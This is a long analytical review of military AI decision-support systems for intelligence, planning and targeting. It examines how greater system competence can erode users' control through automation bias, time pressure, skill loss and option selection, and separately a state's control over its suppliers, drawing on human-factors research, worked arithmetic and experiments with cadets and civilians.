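# Competence and control in military AI for intelligence analysis, planning and decision support

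## What military decision-support systems do, and the two kinds of control at issue

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations for a decision they make themselves. Armed forces use such systems to sift intelligence, draft plans and propose targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. The current debate is about newer, AI-based systems, which learn patterns from large volumes of data. They include machine-learning models that recognise tanks or aircraft in imagery, and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that draft briefings.

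A person still formally makes the decision, but people dispute how much that decision matters once the software becomes competent, meaning that it does its task well and fast, including on unfamiliar cases. Users have good reason to follow such a system, and they may lose the ability to question it. A similar worry is that the more expert the company building the software is, the harder it may be for a government to direct. The two worries involve different parties and call for different evidence.

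### Describing, predicting and recommending

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions of decision-support systems. A system can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict how the situation will develop, or recommend an action. Some systems do only one of these, and others do all three.

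MetaConstellation, a product of the US data company Palantir, is an example of description in intelligence analysis. It combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Computer-vision models detect and track vehicles and structures in the images, while language-processing models search text for signs of hostile actors, their locations and their intent. An analyst can set a rule that triggers an alert, or type a question in plain English. This account comes largely from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

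In planning, a system might forecast enemy troop movements so that a staff can compare courses of action, which are proposed plans for achieving a military task. The staff usually puts several to its commander. In targeting, a system might recommend someone as a target because data on their daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for combining data, finding targets and supporting decisions, both describes and recommends.

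A system's function affects how much control people have over it. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point at a conference panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). When software detects objects in satellite images, its results go to human decision-makers, who have a chance to catch errors, but when software selects actions, Pavlin said, "there is significantly less human buffer".

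### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing its result. Blanchard and Bruun condensed these four phases from US, NATO and Australian doctrine. They add that real operations often move back and forth between phases or run several at once.

In the first phase, commanders set the goals of the targeting effort. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that AI support for this phase was still mostly aspirational, though wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

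In the second phase, staffs develop target lists and choose the means of attack. They use software to nominate and rank targets. One US startup has advertised a chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and international humanitarian law, to help choose a munition for a given target. (International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.) Some commentators think software that maps critical infrastructure could also help protect civilians by improving estimates of the harm an attack would do to them.

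In the third phase, the attack itself, decision-support systems can help track a target or indicate which weapon is available and suitable. One Israeli system reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert its operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. In the fourth phase, software can help assess the damage and inform the review of the operation.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does this only in the third phase of the cycle, so its role is much narrower than that of a decision-support system. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. People make decisions about the weapon in advance and in general terms, for instance by fixing the types of object it may attack, and the weapon applies those decisions to whatever its sensors detect. With a decision-support system, the user decides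 whether to attack each particular target.

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake hurts nobody until a person believes its output and acts on it, so the safeguard is that person's ability to reject it.

Decision support may influence the use of force at least as much. The attack happens in the third phase, but the decision behind it can originate in any of the first three, and decision-support systems can be used in all three. A system that ranks targets influences which ones its users look at. An officer who approves an attack may therefore be choosing from a list shaped by software, and may be unable to see what the software left out.

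### Patriot and the line between advice and autonomy

This distinction is harder to apply to real equipment than to define. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has two operating modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, which Blanchard and Bruun call manual, the system detects and tracks an object but fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, or "auto-fire", it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot therefore works like a decision-support system in semi-automatic mode and as an autonomous weapon in automatic mode, and a crew can change modes with a switch.

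One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States built for nuclear war in the early 1970s. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance directed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army later used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which they can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

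Hawley also doubts that a system's official mode fully reflects how much control its crew has. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". By the same reasoning, a crew that authorises whatever appears on the console in manual mode adds little but delay. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest that policy should consider both a system's built-in properties and how a military configures and uses it, including who may authorise what.

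The Patriot air-defence system illustrates the boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, but it is not an example of AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observes that air-defence systems generally use simple, rule-based software. Under the ICRC's test, a decision-support system can feed information to a weapon without being an autonomous weapon, provided that a human makes the decision.

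Diplomats have not settled the boundary either. A UN group of governmental experts has debated lethal autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under one of its drafts, the *Rolling Text* (2025), a system could count as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a new description, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

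The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover more than the old. A weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would have fallen outside the earlier text, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new text, an analytical engine that processes sensor data for a weapon might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute. It could then need an Article 36 review, the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The group's chair maintains that the new wording does not change the meaning. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has its own definitions, and Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need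 an Overhaul* that people disagree about what the term means there too.

### The user's control over the system

User control is the ability of the people using a system to understand, question, correct and reject its output before acting. Nadibaidze stresses in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that having a person present is not enough. At the panel that Woodcock summarises, Neil Davison of the ICRC listed some of what the person needs: time to deliberate, other information to check the output against, and knowledge of the system's limits, which requires testing. Davison warned that without these the human becomes a spectator or a "rubber stamp". Users of the same software can have very different amounts of control. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the same panel, gave the example of having one, three or five hours to reach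 a decision.

Users show automation bias when they follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject it more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, users fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a convoy the system did not flag. In an error of commission, they act on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a building the system wrongly flagged.

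Both definitions depend on how reliable the system is, which makes the biases hard to detect. A high acceptance rate does not by itself demonstrate automation bias, because an analyst who accepts nearly every recommendation from a system that is nearly always right may be judging well. The analyst's responses when the system is wrong are better evidence. A high rejection rate does not demonstrate control either, since a user who dismisses good advice out of habit has not examined it.

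A broader term, meaningful human control, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. It expresses the idea that people must keep enough control over the use of force to make the judgements that law and ethics require of them. The term has no agreed test. The UN expert group has worked with a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that its meaning was also in dispute at the September 2025 session. Davison defended the focus on human control and agency because it ties the discussion to legal duties. Those duties bind the people using a system. As the ICRC told the UN in 2025, they must comply with the law, and the system cannot do so for them.

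Klonowska thought that the term fits decision support badly. It implies a human who stands above the machine and judges independently, but in practice one often cannot separate the machine's influence from the user's own judgement. It also invites a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. Hawley's experience somewhat supports the second objection. US air defence has long required "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined it, and officials would declare the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. For decision support, it is therefore more informative to ask what users can understand, question, correct and reject, and how long they have to do it.

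### The state's control over its suppliers

The phrase "competence–control trade-off" comes from political science, in particular from work by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl on how those who govern rely on others. *The governor's dilemma*, a 2018 discussion paper by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, starts from the premise that no governor has the capabilities to govern alone. Every governor therefore needs agents, which the better-known 2020 article by all four calls "intermediaries". The trade-off is that competent agents are hard to control, because the governor's need for their contribution gives them leverage, and controlling agents makes them less competent, because it restricts how they develop and use their abilities.

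Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, applied the idea to the United States and the companies that develop autonomous weapons for it. They say a state has control when it prevents "shirking", which is substandard effort, and "slippage", which is the development or use of technology in ways the state does not want, including its spread to rivals. They traced how the US government changed its methods of control between the 1990s and the early 2020s as technology and competition with China developed. Their case study does not cover decision support, and they name data collection and analysis, decision-making and planning as subjects for future research. Their reasoning could well extend to the companies that supply decision-support software, but that would need separate evidence.

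State control over suppliers here means a government's ability to decide what companies build for it, set the terms of use and replace what they supply. The supplier-level trade-off is the claim that a state must give up some of this control to benefit fully from expert companies. The user-level trade-off is the claim that a more competent system leaves its users with less control.

These claims resemble each other partly in wording alone. A company, unlike a targeting program, has interests and can bargain. It can refuse a contract, sell to someone else or insist on conditions, and the state can respond with law, money or a rival product. If an analyst loses control over a targeting program, the likely reasons are lack of time, ignorance of how the program fails, or a habit of agreeing with it. Evidence that the Pentagon struggles to direct its contractors is therefore of very little use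 in judging whether analysts defer to the software's output, and an experiment on analysts is of equally little use in judging the Pentagon's control over contractors.

A state can also have one kind of control without the other. The US Army decided for itself when to run Patriot in automatic mode and how much to train its crews, but in that mode the operators had few ways to influence an engagement. Building a targeting system entirely in government laboratories would not help an officer who had twenty seconds to review each target. The reverse is also possible. Nadibaidze quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying that the company is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". If that is right, Ukraine's government would depend heavily on a foreign firm even if its officers checked every output carefully.

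The two kinds of control sometimes affect each other. Users cannot know a system's limits if the supplier keeps its test results secret, but a government in a strong bargaining position can make disclosure a condition of the contract. It can also use that position to demand more targets per day, which leaves its officers less time to question each one.

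## Theory: why better advice can weaken the user's control, and when it need not

The user-level trade-off is older than today's AI. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the reasoning behind it by studying process plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over tasks people once did by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs get harder as the system improves. A company installs the system because it does the work better than the operator, but still expects the operator to judge whether it is working properly.

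Users of decision-support software have to judge advice from software that may be better at the task than they are, though they seldom have to take over a running process. Judging the advice could become harder as the software becomes more competent, for four reasons. Users become less vigilant when errors are rare. They have less time for each decision when the software produces more output. They lose the skill and independent information they need to check the advice. They also see only the options that the software has selected.

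### How the four mechanisms work

As the software improves, officers become less vigilant because their checks nearly always confirm its output. They have less reason to check thoroughly, so the next error is more likely to get through. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The half-hour figure may not carry over to targeting, since an analyst going through a list of proposed targets is busier than someone watching a quiet dial, but the effect of a long good record probably does.

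The obvious remedies for inattention have weaknesses. Operators who must keep a written log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificially raising the failure rate would keep people alert, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake because they would then distrust the system. An automatic alarm can detect rare faults, but someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

People need time to build up a picture of the situation. Process operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information. A computer can also weigh more factors than any person, and do it faster, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge argued that if people must be able to follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow,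 even where this is technically less efficient. Designers who do this give up some of the system's competence to preserve the user's control.

However, fast software shortens a review only when a headquarters acts on the larger output with the same number of staff. The headquarters could instead produce as many targets as before and spend the time saved on checking them. Air defence is different, because the incoming missile sets the deadline. Thorough checking also adds work. In one experiment that Bainbridge describes, operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

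The third mechanism, the loss of skill, takes longer to appear. People recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and learning whether they were right. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. An imagery analyst who learned to find camouflaged vehicles before the software arrived has comparable experience, but a successor who has only ever accepted or rejected the software's detections does not. Analysts working on targeting also get poorer feedback than plant operators, who often see the result of an action within seconds. An analyst who rejects a proposed target may never learn whether the rejection was correct.

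Even a skilled user needs something to check the advice against. If one platform supplies the recommendation, the images behind it and the summary of the relevant reports, the user can confirm that these agree but not that they are accurate. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem, which is that when a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it is unclear whose decision should stand if the person and the computer disagree.

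More training is the natural response, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most training because their users so rarely have to intervene. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are less hopeful. They apply the idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to the standard remedies, including training, written procedures and better design. Bainbridge had already given one example, noting that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

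Selection of options differs from the other three because it can weaken the control of even an alert, skilled and unhurried user. Reviewing a target list, however carefully, does not bring back what the software left off it. Accuracy may make this worse, because the better the list usually is, the harder it is to justify paying analysts to search outside it. Software that recommends nothing can have a milder version of the same effect. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, give the example of a system that merges sensor data into a common picture for commanders. It proposes no course of action, but it influences what they think and so perhaps what they decide. They add that this is true of any information a person receives, which is a fair warning against treating all influence as lost control. Users lose control when they cannot get at the discarded material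 despite having a reason to.

Some of these mechanisms depend on competence more than others. Greater accuracy directly makes errors rarer, and people lose skills whenever they stop doing the work. The time available depends on how many recommendations a command chooses to process, and the selection of options depends on which part of the work the command gives to the software.

### Stages and levels of automation

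Researchers have a standard scale for describing that last choice, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A person formally decides at every level up to 5, but has a smaller part in the decision at each step.

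*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added four stages of work that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An army might automate the sorting of satellite images almost completely and leave the choice of targets entirely to people. Software that describes or predicts belongs to the first two stages, and software that recommends to the third. An autonomous weapon also covers the fourth.

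Linda Onnasch and colleagues used this scheme in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments to test whether people who get more help from automation do better while it works and worse when it fails. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, counting both higher levels and later stages as more automation. They then correlated these ranks with the results, on a scale from −1 to +1.

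With more automation, routine performance improved (a correlation of +0.51, from 16 experiments), but performance after a complete breakdown, when participants had to do the task by hand, got worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness, the user's grasp of what is going on, also declined (−0.29, from 11 experiments). The correlations were stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to select an action. They were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure seems to rest on only two of the six experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action oneself helps a person stay aware of the situation. If so, moving from a system that maps enemy vehicles to one that proposes which to strike is a bigger step than making the map more detailed.

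These findings call for caution. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about how the degree of automation affects performance, workload or awareness. Most of the participants were students. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, whereas competence is how well it does it. Finally, a complete breakdown is easy to notice, but a targeting system that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier keeps running as normal. The results on situation awareness are more relevant to such mistakes because they include errors of commission and omission.

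*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual work, full automation and partial automation in a simulated targeting task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release. The paper reports that pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation, and recommends on this basis that pilots keep the final decision. This result supports leaving people a meaningful part of the task. However, we cannot tell from it whether the pilots would have noticed that the computer had identified the wrong target, which matters more for decision support than response time does.

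### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how a more accurate system can lead to more mistakes. All the numbers here are invented. The number of errors that a staff acts on is:

errors acted on = recommendations × error rate × share of errors not caught

Suppose a targeting cell has 600 minutes a day to review recommendations. System A produces 50 a day, of which 10% are wrong. The reviewers have 12 minutes for each and catch 60% of the errors, so two of the five wrong recommendations get through. System B produces 500 a day, of which 5% are wrong. The reviewers now have 72 seconds for each and catch only 20% of the errors, so 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations get through.

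| Case | Recommendations a day | Error rate | Errors caught | Time for each | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 10% | 60% | 12 minutes | 2 |
| System B | 500 | 5% | 20% | 72 seconds | 20 |
| System B with ten times the reviewers | 500 | 5% | 60% | 12 minutes | 10 |
| System B at A's volume | 50 | 5% | 60% | 12 minutes | 1 |

System B has half of System A's error rate, but ten times as many errors get past the reviewers. To let through no more errors than with A, the reviewers would have to catch 92% of B's errors in a tenth of the time per recommendation. Hiring ten times as many reviewers would restore the 12 minutes per recommendation, and perhaps the 60% catch rate, but ten errors a day would still get through. The trade-off disappears if the cell uses B to produce only 50 recommendations a day and still catches 60% of the errors, because only one error then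 gets through, half as many as with A.

In this example, the tenfold increase in mistakes comes from the tenfold increase in recommendations. B is wrong half as often, but the weaker review lets through twice the share of errors, so these two changes cancel out. A supporter of B could argue that, if the reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, about 4% of what the cell acts on is wrong under either system, and B supplies 430 more correct recommendations a day. Whether that justifies the additional mistakes depends on whether the armed force needed the extra strikes, which can't be determined from the error rate.

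Fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean more control, either. Suppose a System C gives 50 recommendations a day, of which 1% are wrong, to reviewers who approve everything. One error gets through every two days, far fewer than with A, but the users have no control. They will find this out when conditions change, for example when an enemy learns to disguise its vehicles and C's error rate rises to 30%. Fifteen errors a day would then get through, compared with six if C had A's reviewers, who catch 60% of errors.

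The formula counts errors of commission but not errors of omission, in which the software fails to recommend something it should have. It also takes the catch rate as given, although that rate falls as volume and accuracy rise, and only experiments on people can establish by how much.

### Shneiderman: automation and control as separate dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the idea that automation must reduce human control. He blames this idea on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which form a single scale from human control to full automation, so that any gain in one is a loss in the other. He proposes separate axes for human control and automation, so that a design can be high or low on each, and the aim is usually to be high on both.

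One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera that sets the focus and aperture and corrects for shaking hands, while the user still frames the picture, previews it and can tap the screen to change the focus. Another is a hospital pump for pain relief. A basic pump delivers a fixed dose. A better one lets patients press for more, uses sensors and machine learning to work out a safe amount, shows them why there is a limit, and reports to a control centre that watches hundreds of pumps. The better pump is more automated and also gives the patient more control. The design principles behind such examples include showing the user the relevant objects continuously, giving feedback on each action and making actions reversible.

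These examples show that the trade-off is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence of how often a military system will avoid it. The photographer can see the scene directly, judge the picture in a moment and take another. An officer reviewing a target often knows the scene only through the system, may have to wait days for an assessment of the strike, and cannot undo the strike. The camera works so well for the photographer partly because the photographer has independent information about the scene, which a targeting officer may lack.

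Interface design can address the selection of options by displaying rejected candidates, letting users change the criteria and showing how the list changes in response. The framework gives less help with time pressure. Shneiderman notes that in fields such as medicine and law there may be time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or investigate further, but places defensive weapons among the applications where there is no time for human intervention. Many targeting decisions fall somewhere between the two, and the workload that commanders impose can push them towards either end. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which adopts the same two axes, gives a civilian example of the fast end, in which trading algorithms could destabilise a market before any trader can react, so that the traders' authority would have no effect.

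Shneiderman concedes that "difficult questions remain" about people losing skills that they may need when automation fails, and about staying alert when they seldom have to act. Shneiderman also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, without which it is hard to show that a design is high on both. The argument refutes the claim that more automation always means less control. It does not refute the narrower claim that competent systems tend to make their users less attentive and less practised, though it offers good design practice for addressing that risk.

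The criticism of one-dimensional thinking also applies better to the ten levels than to the model that Parasuraman and colleagues built on them. Their model sets a level for each stage separately, so a military can already use it to specify heavy automation of analysis while leaving humans free to choose the action.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay: cheaper prediction, more valuable judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020) reach an optimistic conclusion about the importance of people by a different route. *Artificial Intelligence in War* divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to civilians a commander will accept to destroy the tank. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods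 that people use with it become more valuable, as when cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so it should raise the demand for human judgment.

How far this applies to a task depends on whether data are plentiful and whether people can specify the judgment clearly in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to do well where both conditions hold, as in logistics. Where neither holds, as in strategy and command, people keep the advantage. Automation is risky when the goal is clearly defined but data are sparse, and their example is targeting error. For intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgments are difficult, they recommend that people and machines work together, and warn that people must put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the AI.

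Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why an armed force should want more judgment, but wanting more does not ensure that it gets more. When a baker's customers buy more butter, dairies respond to the price. Nobody pays a targeting cell according to how well it questions recommendations, and a commander may value judgment highly while giving each officer 72 seconds to exercise it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning about time supports the same conclusion as the worked example. They say that each prediction needs its own act of judgment when nobody can specify the judgment in advance. Ten times as many predictions then need ten times as much judgment, which a staff of fixed size cannot provide.

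Goldfarb and Lindsay are most persuasive on skill. They expect that even junior personnel will have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it serves the mission, and they urge militaries not to underestimate the education required. This agrees with Bainbridge's conclusion about training, but Bainbridge also explains how using the system erodes the knowledge that training is meant to provide. The economic argument omits this effect. It also does not address vigilance, which an auditor can lose after a thousand correct results even while understanding why auditing matters.

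When AI helps select options, the user's control depends largely on who exercises judgment and when, which Goldfarb and Lindsay regard as an open question for any AI system. Somebody has to decide how confident the software must be before it puts a person on a target list. Setting that threshold means weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed target, so it is a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. If an engineer sets it months earlier, the officer who approves the target may never know that anyone made a choice. People would still supply the judgment, as the theory expects, but the user would not be one of them. Language models that draft whole courses of action make prediction and judgment even harder to separate, because a draft plan combines forecasts with assumptions about acceptable losses.

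The later version of the argument is compatible with a loss of control. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that AI needs good data and clear judgment to be useful, and accept that war may not provide them. Lindsay (2023) develops the contrast with business in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Commercial AI has abundant data and many chances to learn, while wars are rare, confused and unlike one another. An opponent also has a strong incentive to change the problem once a system has become good at solving it. Accuracy in exercises may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in combat, and users who had become less vigilant because of it would be unprepared if the system did worse in combat.

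### A simulation of people and software assessing proportionality

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a computer model. The model represents a human and an AI agent jointly assessing proportionality, the legal requirement to weigh expected harm to civilians against the anticipated military advantage. The team is planning a cyberattack on the air defences of an imaginary coastal city, and the attack might also cut hospital data links. No people took part, and the results follow from the equations and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose.

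The model tracks six quantities over a planning window of one hour: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the authority delegated to the AI, and the human's mental workload. The rule for authority illustrates the method:

rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35. The awareness and uncertainty terms cancel out, leaving a rate of +0.18, so the AI gains authority immediately even though trust is modest and the situation is uncertain. For about 30 minutes the human and the AI learn from each other, authority rises gradually, and the proportionality score (advantage set against harm) stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight rules can smoothly reduce the AI's authority, so authority falls abruptly. The military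 advantage falls with it, while the expected harm remains high. The score is positive for only 44% of the window, and the planners would have to delay, abort or start again.

Maathuis and Cools consider their model useful partly because it reproduces behaviour expected from doctrine, such as the withdrawal of authority under uncertainty. That is weak support, since they wrote this behaviour into the rules. They also made military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so some of the trade-off between delegation and legality is an assumption of the model. In the workload equation as printed, the human's workload grows faster as the AI's authority increases, which contradicts their description of delegation as relieving that workload.

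The simulation suggests that timing, which the arithmetic of Systems A and B leaves out, may matter. A rule that reduces reliance on software when conditions worsen can still fail if it acts too late or too abruptly for the staff to take the work back. We cannot tell from the model whether real planning staffs behave this way.

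## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

The calculations for Systems A and B used an assumed rate at which reviewers catch errors. Experimenters can measure this rate by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Few such experiments have involved military tasks, and even fewer have involved military personnel, so much of the evidence comes from students, doctors and members of the public.

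### The aircraft-identification experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn thought the general public suitable because they saw no reason why the relatively junior personnel who do this work should perform differently.

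Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of ten or seven seconds. The last five rounds were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden.

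In each round, participants gave a first answer and then usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or "still undergoing testing". Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

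The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was right about half the time regardless of who supposedly gave it or how well tested the adviser supposedly was. The experiment therefore varied what people believed about the adviser's competence, but not the competence itself.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so the advice differed from a participant's first answer only about half the time. If participants never changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the rounds in which it differed.

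Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to depend on how much people knew about it. They combined quiz results, familiarity with the subject and practical experience into an index of AI background. People with the lowest scores switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate score and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The 16% figure therefore depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted.

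Some switches correct a mistake, so a low switching rate is not the same as good judgement. In the same study, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped them tell good advice from bad.

Describing the AI as extensively tested had a small effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's regression, it raised switching by less than two percentage points, and people with below-average trust in AI largely ignored the description. Moving from the easier to the harder rounds raised switching by about three and a half points. In this setting, then, trouble seeing the aircraft made people defer to the AI more than a good opinion of the software did.

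### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to become Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
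| Changed answer, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was poorly tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

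The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. The last two rows differ because about half of the AI's recommendations were right, and nobody could follow wrong advice in those rounds. The final row is the better estimate of how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. It also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not explain the difference. The omission of rounds without advice from the summary statistics cannot explain it, because counting them as rounds without a switch would lower the rates only to about 12% for cadets and 20% for civilians. The text may count only one kind of switch, such as switches to a wrong answer, which would roughly halve the figures, but this is a guess. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians, so the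 comparison between the groups still holds. The absolute rates are uncertain, including those for well-tested and poorly tested advisers, which come from the text.

Kahn and colleagues put most emphasis on how the cadets responded to testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, whereas testing made little difference to the matched civilians. Neither group responded much differently to a human adviser than to an AI. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was well calibrated, and it was reasonable to give more weight to a tested adviser. But the well-tested advice was no more accurate, so the result shows that cadets respond to information about testing, not that they can recognise a bad recommendation. It also fits the user-level trade-off to some degree, since a reputation for competence made the cadets more deferential.

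Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds, far more often than automation bias. This figure is hard to accept because they counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, apparently including rounds in which the participant had been right from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper's count is 516, so it must include nearly all of them, whether or not the advice differed from the cadet's answer. Only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so a 44% aversion rate across all of them would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. Most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and received advice that matched it. The experiment therefore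 provides little evidence that future officers ignore good advice.

The cadets' greater skill complicates the comparison too. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests, even if the advice turns out to be wrong, while a cadet who scores 77% has much better reason to keep their own answer. The gap in skill also undermines the original argument for using the general public as a stand-in for military personnel.

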